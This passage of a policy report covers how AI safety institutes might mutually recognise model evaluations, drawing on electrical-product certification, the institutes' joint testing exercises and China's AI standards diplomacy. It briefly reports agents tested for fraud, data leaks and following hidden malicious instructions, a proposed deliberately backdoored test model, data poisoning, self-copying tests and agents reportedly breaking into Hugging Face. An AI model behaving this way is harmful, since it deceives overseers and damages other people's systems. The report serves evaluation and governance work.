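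The laboratory must also be competent. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires trained staff, calibrated equipment, valid methods and an estimate of the uncertainty in each measurement. It applies to laboratories of all kinds, so it doesn't set limits for particular products, such as how hot a kettle's handle may get.

Laboratories check their results against one another by measuring the same item, an exercise called proficiency testing. Suppose ten laboratories measure the temperature of one heating element. The organiser sets a reference value of 85.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.0 °C for judging the results. A laboratory's score is its error divided by the standard deviation. A laboratory that reports 86.2 °C scores 1.2, which is acceptable. One that reports 88.5 °C scores 3.5, above the usual limit of 3, and has to look for a fault in its equipment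 or method.

IECEE adds peer assessment, in which experts from other members' certification bodies and laboratories inspect a body or laboratory on site. Under the process described in IEC's *Comparison of some elements of the Peer Assessment Process* (2015), experts reassess each one every three years on a selection of the standards it covers. The China Quality Certification Centre (CQC, 2025) reported in June 2025 that it had passed a reassessment by experts from Singapore and Slovenia. IEC's *CAB Policy of Peer Assessment Fundamentals* (2017) requires members to supply assessors as well as receive them.

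A manufacturer can choose any body that issues certificates for its product, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. In 2015 IECEE's secretariat checked certificates about once a year for errors such as a wrong factory address, but did not check their technical content. Assessors also billed the organisations they inspected, whereas IEC's separate system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres collects the money and pays the assessors itself, because its members worried about conflicts of interest. IECEE does have two independent reviewers check a quarter of the assessment reports, and a body that doubts a certificate can retest the product.

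### Accreditation and the WTO

Outside the CB Scheme, most countries rely on accreditation bodies to check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. These bodies recognise one another's work through a worldwide arrangement, so a laboratory accredited in Brazil should count as competent in Japan. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories until 2026. In October 2025, ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* counted 121 accreditation bodies in the arrangement and more than 114,600 laboratories accredited by them.

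On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), took over the work of ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum, ILAC's counterpart for certification. According to UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, the new organisation's single recognition arrangement replaces the two that ILAC and the Forum had.

Accreditation shows that a laboratory is generally competent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a particular result. IECEE considers accreditation but doesn't require it. IEC's 2015 comparison described accreditation as having little value when a body first applies, because IECEE's own rules were so detailed and accreditation bodies worked in different ways. An AI safety institute that met ISO/IEC 17025 would probably still have to let its partners examine how it tests models.

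The TBT Agreement encourages governments to use both kinds of arrangement. Article 6 requires them to accept foreign test results and certificates "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They can ask for consultations first, and accreditation counts as evidence of competence. They are also encouraged to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks. Under Article 9, they must create and join international systems for conformity assessment where practicable. A government that isn't satisfied can still refuse a result. The Agreement also may not cover a model on a remote server.

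### Accepting assessments of AI models

Chan, Alden and Bjola, in an article for the G7's 2026 summit in Évian, propose that G7 governments accept one another's assessments of high-risk AI agents before deployment. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software. They suggest starting with areas like autonomous cyber defence and systems that support military decisions. They also want a shared way to report incidents involving agents in critical sectors.

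The article acknowledges that governments have no agreed international standards for these assessments, and presents mutual recognition as a useful step before full harmonisation. The CB Scheme works in the opposite order, because under its 2006 rules success "presupposes" reasonably similar national standards. Article 6 of the TBT Agreement gives the proposal some support, since it doesn't require identical procedures. But governments would need to have tried two different AI tests on the same models to judge whether they give equivalent assurance. Military systems also seem a hard place to start, because governments are least willing to share details of them.

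Even with an agreed test, an AI evaluation is harder to reuse in another country than a test report on a kettle. The result depends on the prompts, the tools available to the model, and how much time and computing power the testers use. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards after the test. Under the CB Scheme's 2006 rules, a certificate can cover up to three described modifications to a product before the product needs a new certificate. An AI report would have to identify the exact version tested and list the changes that would make the result out of date.

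Testers' effort matters most when they find nothing. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a cyberattack, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 nearly 5% of the time. That calculation covers only the prompts and tools the testers used, and the rate might be much higher with better ones. If the model succeeds, the testers can give another institute a record of the attack to check, so governments could accept findings of danger fairly easily. But developers mainly want other countries to accept findings of safety, which require much more trust in the testers.

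Comparison exercises could build some of that trust, and the Network's joint testing exercises are an early form. But if two institutes get different results from the same model, they have no reference value to show which is right. One solution might be to train a model to show a known dangerous skill only under certain prompts, then see which institutes find it.

Secrecy causes a different problem. The Kenyan body receives the full report on the kettle and keeps it confidential, but an AI safety institute may have access to a model only under an agreement with the developer, and may not be free to share what it learns. Its test questions about weapons may also be secret, though peer assessors could inspect its methods without taking copies of the questions away. In IEC's scheme for electronic components, someone from the secretariat leads each assessment team, partly to protect confidential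 records. The institutes would need an assessment leader whom all the governments involved trusted with security secrets.

AI developers may have to do some of the testing themselves, since they have the models. The CB Scheme has almost 2,000 authorised manufacturers' laboratories, and IECEE's guide describes several levels for supervising them. At the strictest level, outside staff run the tests at the manufacturer's premises, while at the loosest, the manufacturer's staff run them and the certification body checks the report. An institute could similarly supervise a developer less closely as the developer's results proved reliable.

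Governments also have few agreed pass marks for AI. A kettle's certificate shows that it meets a standard, but an institute may only be able to report how often a model completed an attack. The CB Scheme may offer a precedent for this too. IECEE's *Rules operational documents guides* lists a "statement of test results" for its energy-efficiency service. An AI version could report the measurements and leave each government to decide what risk to accept.

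The institutes probably couldn't just add AI models to the CB Scheme. It covers electrical equipment in 23 categories, one of them cybersecurity, so a household robot could fit but a model on a server would not. IECEE's rules also forbid any extension that would create a discernible risk of liability for IEC, and certifying a model that was later used to attack a power grid might create such a risk.

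AI safety institutes could copy the way the IEC scheme grows. The scheme starts to apply to a standard once three member countries recognise certificates for it and at least one of their certification bodies can issue them. Three institutes could begin with a single cyberattack test, a common report and an agreement to inspect one another's work. China could later join for that test alone, without joining the Network or seeing any questions about biological weapons. Under the same rules, it would have to accept the other countries' results before they accepted its own, and let their experts into its laboratories, as CQC did for electrical products.

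## The international network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes have been testing models together since late 2024 through the Network, which has so far run three joint exercises and produced a list of shared principles and a guidance document. The institutes have published no agreement to accept one another's results.

### A forum with few written rules

The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their mission statement describes it as a "forum" for technical expertise, with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. The US institute became the first chair, according to NIST's launch fact sheet, and the members left governance and the timing of meetings for later discussion.

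In September 2024, US cabinet secretaries Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken announced the Network's members and confirmed that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Germany and Italy had also been possible members because they had signed the Seoul statement. The Network doesn't seem to have published an admission rule since then, so it is unclear whom Germany would have to persuade to join, or whether one objection could keep it out.

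The Network also has no published voting procedure, and it appears to have no legal personality or budget of its own. At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research. SIIA, a US software industry association, reports that South Korea pledged $7.2 million of this over four years for research on AI-generated content, and that the US Agency for International Development allocated $3.8 million to AI safety work in partner countries. Those two sums made up nearly all of the total, and neither was a payment into a common fund.

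*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends a secretariat to manage admissions, terms of reference and funding, among other things. Instead, Britain has been Network Coordinator since December 2025 and took on turning the members' discussions into guidance. ANSI similarly runs the secretariat of SC 42, but the ISO/IEC Directives let other members challenge its proposals. The Network has no published rule for challenging its coordinator.

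The members usually meet alongside machine-learning conferences, as they did in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026. This makes it easy to bring in researchers and companies. Attendance varies, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources doesn't list Kenya among the members present in Vancouver.

### How "safety" left the name

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, when Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick gave it a new mandate that kept some of a safety institute's work but changed its purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. Lutnick also told it to evaluate American and foreign models for national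 security risks, and to represent American interests against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome.

Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the Network dropped "Safety" from its name that December. The UK government attributed the Network's new name to the members' changing priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex headlined its report "International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'". The members haven't publicly linked the change to American policy, but "AI Safety Institutes" had become an awkward title because the two oldest institutes no longer used the phrase.

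The Network's work has changed less than its name. Even in the 2024 pilot exercise, the members wanted to compare testing methods rather than judge whether a model was safe. But their subject has narrowed. In July 2025 Australia and Canada led a research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content, but the Network's main publications since the renaming are all about how to evaluate models.

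### The joint testing exercises

| Exercise | Models | Test material | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (October–November 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Singapore, the UK and the US |
| Languages (February 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, on five kinds of harm | Singapore for every language; Australia and Japan repeated one each |
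| Agents: fraud and data leaks (July 2025) | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents: cybersecurity (July 2025) | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | Australia, the EU and the UK |

The dates for the later exercises are those of the results. The February 2025 exercise also had a cybersecurity strand.

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then reviewed one another's code and transcripts. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different code to pick out the final answer, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024). If a limit cuts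 the model off before it finishes its reasoning, a problem it could have solved counts as a failure. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The British and American teams also got different scores on a reading test, but this time neither had made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is probably closer to the model's best performance. A government worried about misuse would want the American kind of test, because a determined attacker would refine the instructions too.

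### Judges, translators and broken puzzles

In the later exercises, another AI model judged the answers and human annotators checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the annotators disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the AI judge had accepted.

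A low overall rate of disagreement can hide the errors that matter most. Human annotators judged 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable. The AI judge missed 40 of these harmful answers, about half, even though it was wrong about acceptability in only 10% of all the answers.

Translation and local law caused other differences. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Canadian annotators pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* couldn't test for copyright violations in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from what the models wrote rather than how the annotators read it.

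Agents were harder to score than chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that tested whether an agent would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One agent passed 46% of them on average and the other 23%. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools.

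The agents did better in Farsi than in English when a harmless request led them to text containing hidden malicious instructions. The Canadian annotators suspected that the agents were just worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good score on a test like this is weak evidence of safety if the model lacks the skill to misbehave.

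In the cybersecurity strand, the British, EU and Australian teams ran each puzzle ten times and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse but had little effect on the other.

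Counting one attempt rather than ten could make a bigger difference. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39.

Errors in the puzzles caused some of the failures. One puzzle's instructions referred to the file encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, and this alone caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have been too low.

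### Who did what

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented roles of all ten members in the three joint exercises and finds that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of them. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no member from India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live.

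Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. Dividing up the work saves money, though, and the records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. Kenya also relies on foreign tests of electrical products in the CB Scheme, but there it can check each report against a published standard. An institute that has never run an AI test would find it harder to spot a token limit set too low in someone else's test.

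### Eight principles and five open questions

The members looked for common ground at their San Diego meeting and in February 2026 published eight areas of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should, for example, decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and take account of different languages and cultures. The joint exercises had shown the need for these practices. However, none of the principles specifies a test or a number, so an institute could agree to all eight without changing its work much.

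The five open questions are closer to real disagreements. Some evaluators start with a "risk model", an account of how what they are measuring could lead to real-world harm. The members and the companies they consulted didn't settle whether every evaluation needs one, or how flexible a report template should be.

Individual institutes have since published papers on three of the questions, and AISI summarised these papers in July 2026. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask what decision a result could change, and to start with light tests before moving to deeper ones. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it, and Canada's considers what evaluators should disclose. Each institute published under its own name, so the papers don't commit the other members.

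### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for third-party evaluators, such as a firm that tests a model before a bank adopts it. The document covers using existing tests that a computer can score, mainly tests of what a model can do, rather than building new ones.

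Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then check that the test measures it. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, might measure a model's knowledge of biology but not whether it could help anyone in a laboratory.

Evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way. They may vary the instructions if they want to see the best each model can do, since wording that suits one model may not suit another. By this reasoning, the British and American teams in the pilot used the same reading test to answer two different questions.

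Capability elicitation means adjusting things such as a model's instructions and settings to bring out abilities it might not otherwise show. Evaluators may fit their instructions to the particular test questions and get a score that is too high, so they should split the questions into three separate groups. With 100 questions, they might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to refine the instructions and 25 for the final score.

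This makes the score fairer but less precise. If a model answers about half of those 25 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. The Network offers the proportions only as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a much larger test could save more questions for the end.

Evaluators should save the full logs of both the model under test and any AI judge. They should also record the model's version, the settings, the version of the testing code, and whether the developer's safeguards were switched off. The records should name the company that ran the model, because two companies may run the same model in different ways that affect its abilities. With these records, another institute could look for the kind of fault that lowered Singapore's maths score.

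The guidance draws on NIST AI 800-2, the US measurement agency's document on the same kind of testing, for its main principles of test design and refers readers to it for detail throughout. NIST had noted in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Other institutes also contributed, including Britain's with its method for elicitation and Singapore's with its starter kit for testing applications. Starting from one country's text is common in standards work and probably saved a lot of time. But the version the Network cites is an initial public draft, and the United States can revise it without asking the other nine members.

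The Network's document is voluntary advice for repeated use, as many standards are, but it is not a formal standard. The Network calls it best practice, and no recognised standards body has approved it. The Network hasn't published a ballot on the text or a procedure for revising it. An auditor would struggle to certify anyone against it, because it leaves many choices to evaluators as long as they explain and record them. Two laboratories could both follow it and still report scores nine points apart, as the British and American teams did on the reading test.

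### What strains the group, and what may hold it together

The members need evaluations for different purposes. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the members agreed on what makes a test valid, that could influence what the AI Office expects from developers. The British institute, by contrast, can only advise. The members also have different resources. In an early comparison, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* found that Britain had secured £100 million until 2030, while the US institute's funding was uncertain.

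CAISI has also been open about pursuing national aims in the Network, including promoting approaches that reflect American values and countering "authoritarian influence". Other governments presumably have national aims too, but the aim of countering authoritarian influence makes it hard to imagine CAISI agreeing to admit China. It might also put off countries that would rather not choose between the United States and China.

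American involvement in the joint work has been uneven. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not join the agent exercise, whose results came out a month after CAISI received its new mandate. The other institutes still used CAISI's version of one of the hacking tests, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting later that year.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies other than CAISI the lead on access to models before release. Early access lets a tester find problems while the developer can still fix them. If CAISI gets less early access, it may have less first-hand experience to share with the Network. The other agencies could pass on what they learn, but they may be more reluctant than a measurement agency to discuss it with foreign governments.

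The best argument for the narrower remit is that the Network has survived. CAISI stayed after the US president and its own mandate changed, and all ten founding members still belonged in July 2026. Institutes can agree to hold back some test questions for the final score even if their governments disagree about how dangerous AI is or whether to regulate it. Those disagreements would have immediately hindered a group that tried to set safety limits. This evidence is only circumstantial, because CAISI might have stayed anyway in a group that requires so little of its members.

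The narrow remit has also kept the Network away from harder subjects. The July guidance leaves out AI agents, tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which a government needs to know to decide whether a model is safe enough.

The members plan to emphasize agents in their next guidance. AISI expects this work to involve coordinating with standards bodies, but the Network doesn't appear to have a formal link with ISO or IEC. Its closest connection is probably through Singapore, which led much of the joint testing and has proposed an SC 42 standard for testing generative AI. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues still counted ten members and found no published joint exercise more recent than the July 2025 one on agents.

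## China's routes into AI standards and safety talks

China is not a member of the Network, but it takes part in AI standards and safety talks in at least four other ways. A different Chinese body is in charge of each, so a foreign institute that wants to discuss testing with China first has to work out which one to ask.

| Route | Who represents China | Who else takes part | What it has produced |
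|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC and ITU | The national standards body in ISO and IEC; the industry ministry in ITU | Most countries | 78 AI standards that China led, by its own count |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese universities, laboratories and institutes | Chinese AI companies | Updated company safety commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | The national government | Mostly emerging economies; 29 countries signed | A founding agreement |
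| US–China dialogue | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | The US Treasury and Trade Representative | An agreement to set up an incident channel |

### ISO, IEC and ITU

The Standardization Administration of China holds the country's seats in ISO and IEC. It belongs to a government regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). In SC 42, China has one vote and, as of November 2024, one of the 13 working-group convenors.

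China's market regulator, SAMR, announced in November 2026 that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of them are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

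This count is hard to compare with SC 42's own figures because the announcement doesn't name the committees, separate published standards from drafts or define what counts as leading. In June 2026, SC 42 had 43 published documents and 49 in development. If all 29 of China's general standards were among these 92, China would have led just under a third of the committee's work, a large share for one of 49 P-members.

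One of China's projects is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which SAMR says China developed jointly with several other countries. It covers problems such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone corrupts training data to make a model misbehave. SAMR calls it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. It is probably the SC 42 guidance on generative AI risks that had reached the committee draft stage in June. If so, other countries can still change it. Such guidance usually sets no requirements, and an AI safety institute probably couldn't use it to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

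China is also active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. ITU's members are governments, but companies can join its technical work. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries have adopted. China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported.

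Critics accuse China of manipulating standards bodies, for example by telling its companies how to vote or by flooding committees with weak proposals. The US State Department made a related complaint, telling Capelouto that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and "adherence to substandard Chinese technical standards". This complaint concerns the effects on countries that adopt the standards, and doesn't show that China broke or abused a committee's rules to get them approved.

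Some of the best-known standards proposals backed by the Chinese government have failed. In 2006 the members of ISO/IEC JTC 1 rejected WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, and approved a rival from the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners asked ITU to work on New IP, a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and internet engineers objected, and ITU didn't adopt it.

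These cases suggest that China can't simply push a standard through when other countries are paying attention. The driving rules succeeded with the support of competitors that had good reason to read them closely. The facial recognition standards are more worrying, because many of the countries that adopted them probably had few experts to examine them. A handful of cases can't establish how Chinese proposals usually fare. That would require comparing the share of Chinese proposals that pass with the share for other countries, but SAMR's count leaves out any that failed.

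The practical risk for AI safety institutes is a committee that few experts from other countries attend. Institutes can reduce this risk by sending staff, through their national bodies, to the working groups where China leads a project.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute. Like the first AI safety institutes, it has no regulatory powers, but unlike them it relies on its members for testing.

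The association has helped get safety promises from Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the companies updated these commitments at a session the association convened in July 2025. Five more companies signed, and the new text asks signatories to do more to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields". The promises are voluntary and hard for outsiders to check. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

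Other parts of the Chinese government hold legal power over AI companies. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before launch. Companies have to show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination. A national standards committee, TC260, wrote more detailed specifications for these assessments, covering 31 kinds of risk. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, although a non-binding TC260 framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

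The association's members do some work similar to that of the AI safety institutes. CAICT tested 15 Chinese models that write computer code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a complete cyberattack program from a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's release.

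For biological risks, that framework recommends two existing benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both mainly from American organisations. Chinese and Western testers could therefore compare some results without first agreeing on a new test. They would still have to agree on how to run the existing ones, since the Network's own members got different scores from the same benchmark.

In July 2026, CAICT also launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe it as a call for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. They don't mention any joint test or guidance from the initiative so far.

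The initiative overlaps in subject with the Network, but is addressed to organisations in any country rather than to ten fixed members. Singapore's institute, for example, might contribute its multilingual test questions without asking the Network to admit China. Before contributing anything sensitive, an institute would want to know who could see it. Public benchmarks would be easier to start with, particularly in languages that the Network's testers have struggled with.

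### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the APEC summit later that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Pakistan is a founding member. No major Western democracy has joined, and Tanner and colleagues report that few African countries have taken part.

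China argues that a few rich countries shouldn't control AI, and it offers to help WAICO's members build their own. In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi criticised governments for "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This argument had gained some force in June, when the United States abruptly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Capelouto describes serious disruption for foreign companies and governments that used them. A government that downloads a Chinese model with open weights can keep running it even if China later changes its policy.

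This concern about access could affect what WAICO's members accept as a safety standard. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A test that only a few well-funded companies could afford to run would probably draw this objection. Members would be more likely to accept a published method that a university could repeat cheaply.

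Xi also promised to help align global rules and technical standards through WAICO. Accounts of its launch don't describe a standards committee, voting rules or a procedure for approving documents, so it isn't clear how WAICO would do this. It could encourage its members to adopt ISO and IEC standards, which would help keep the tracks consistent, or it could write its own.

If WAICO wrote its own standards, their status under WTO law would depend partly on whether its charter let every WTO member join and take part, as the tuna ruling requires. If it did, the standards might qualify as international standards even if the United States chose not to join.

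Some observers think WAICO is mostly for show. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which policy experts said it was more about optics than clear commitments. Some also thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy. Capelouto quotes the researcher Kyle Chan, who similarly finds the diplomacy symbolically significant but short of substance.

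The sceptics are right about WAICO's record so far, since its main product is the agreement that creates it. But WAICO is only a few months old, and the Network took 20 months after its launch to publish its first guidance document, although its members had already tested a model together by the time it launched. A joint test or a published standard from WAICO would be good evidence against the sceptics.

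Many of the governments China wants to attract remain open to both Chinese and American technology. Tanzania is developing a national AI model that local companies can build on with either Chinese or American models, and Cameroon runs a pilot system for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. China itself joined the United States, the EU and others in a September statement by G20 ministers on standards and other subjects. Membership of WAICO therefore needn't stop a country from using tests or standards from elsewhere.

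### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. AI came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed there to launch a dialogue, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, but Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the presidents discussed the idea without formalising it. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

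On 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

Four days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but they use different names. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says the two countries agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese version in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus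 on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) still calls it an AI dialogue.

### Who leads the American side

The Treasury leads for the United States, and the Trade Representative took part in the September talks. No public reports of the talks mention CAISI, though its staff may be advising in private.

The Treasury also has a leading role at home under Executive Order 14409. As Tanner and colleagues explain, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lead this scheme, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

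Yet CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models. If the two governments want to compare testing methods, CAISI has more obviously relevant experience than the Treasury. China's delegation has a similar gap. He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy, and reports of the talks don't mention the China AI Safety and Development Association or CAICT.

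### An incident channel without a threshold

The incident channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious problem with one of its AI models. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. China might take this for a deliberate attack by the US government. US officials could call promptly to explain that it was an accident, but Chinese officials would have to believe them. Such a break-in is plausible, because in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

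Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the US and China only have to recognise that both are vulnerable to use such a channel, even if they don't trust each other's strategic aims. Sun thinks it would work better with named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. As of mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

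The two governments could compare existing rules to agree which incidents are serious enough for a call. China's TC260 guidelines sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

But these rules tell companies when to report to their own government, and a government may be much slower to admit a failure to a rival. Earlier hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

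### From testing practices to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would bring the dialogue much closer to the work of AI safety institutes, but China's summary of the September agreement did not list testing as a subject.

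Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of 18–19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't describe an agreement on military AI. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing practices or any progress on the incident channel. Officials may have discussed both in private, but so far Bessent has said only that he expected the exchange.

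There is good reason to doubt that it will go far. Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

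The two governments also accuse each other of bad faith. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. China called the accusation groundless. A government that suspects the other of bad faith will hesitate to share detailed test results, which could reveal where its companies' safeguards fail.

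Supporters of the dialogue argue that it is useful even between rivals. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials see the dialogue as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Testing methods suit that approach. The Network's guidance is already public, so American and Chinese testers could discuss it without revealing secret test questions about weapons. They could then run the same public benchmark on an open-weight model and compare their scores, as the Network's members did in their pilot.

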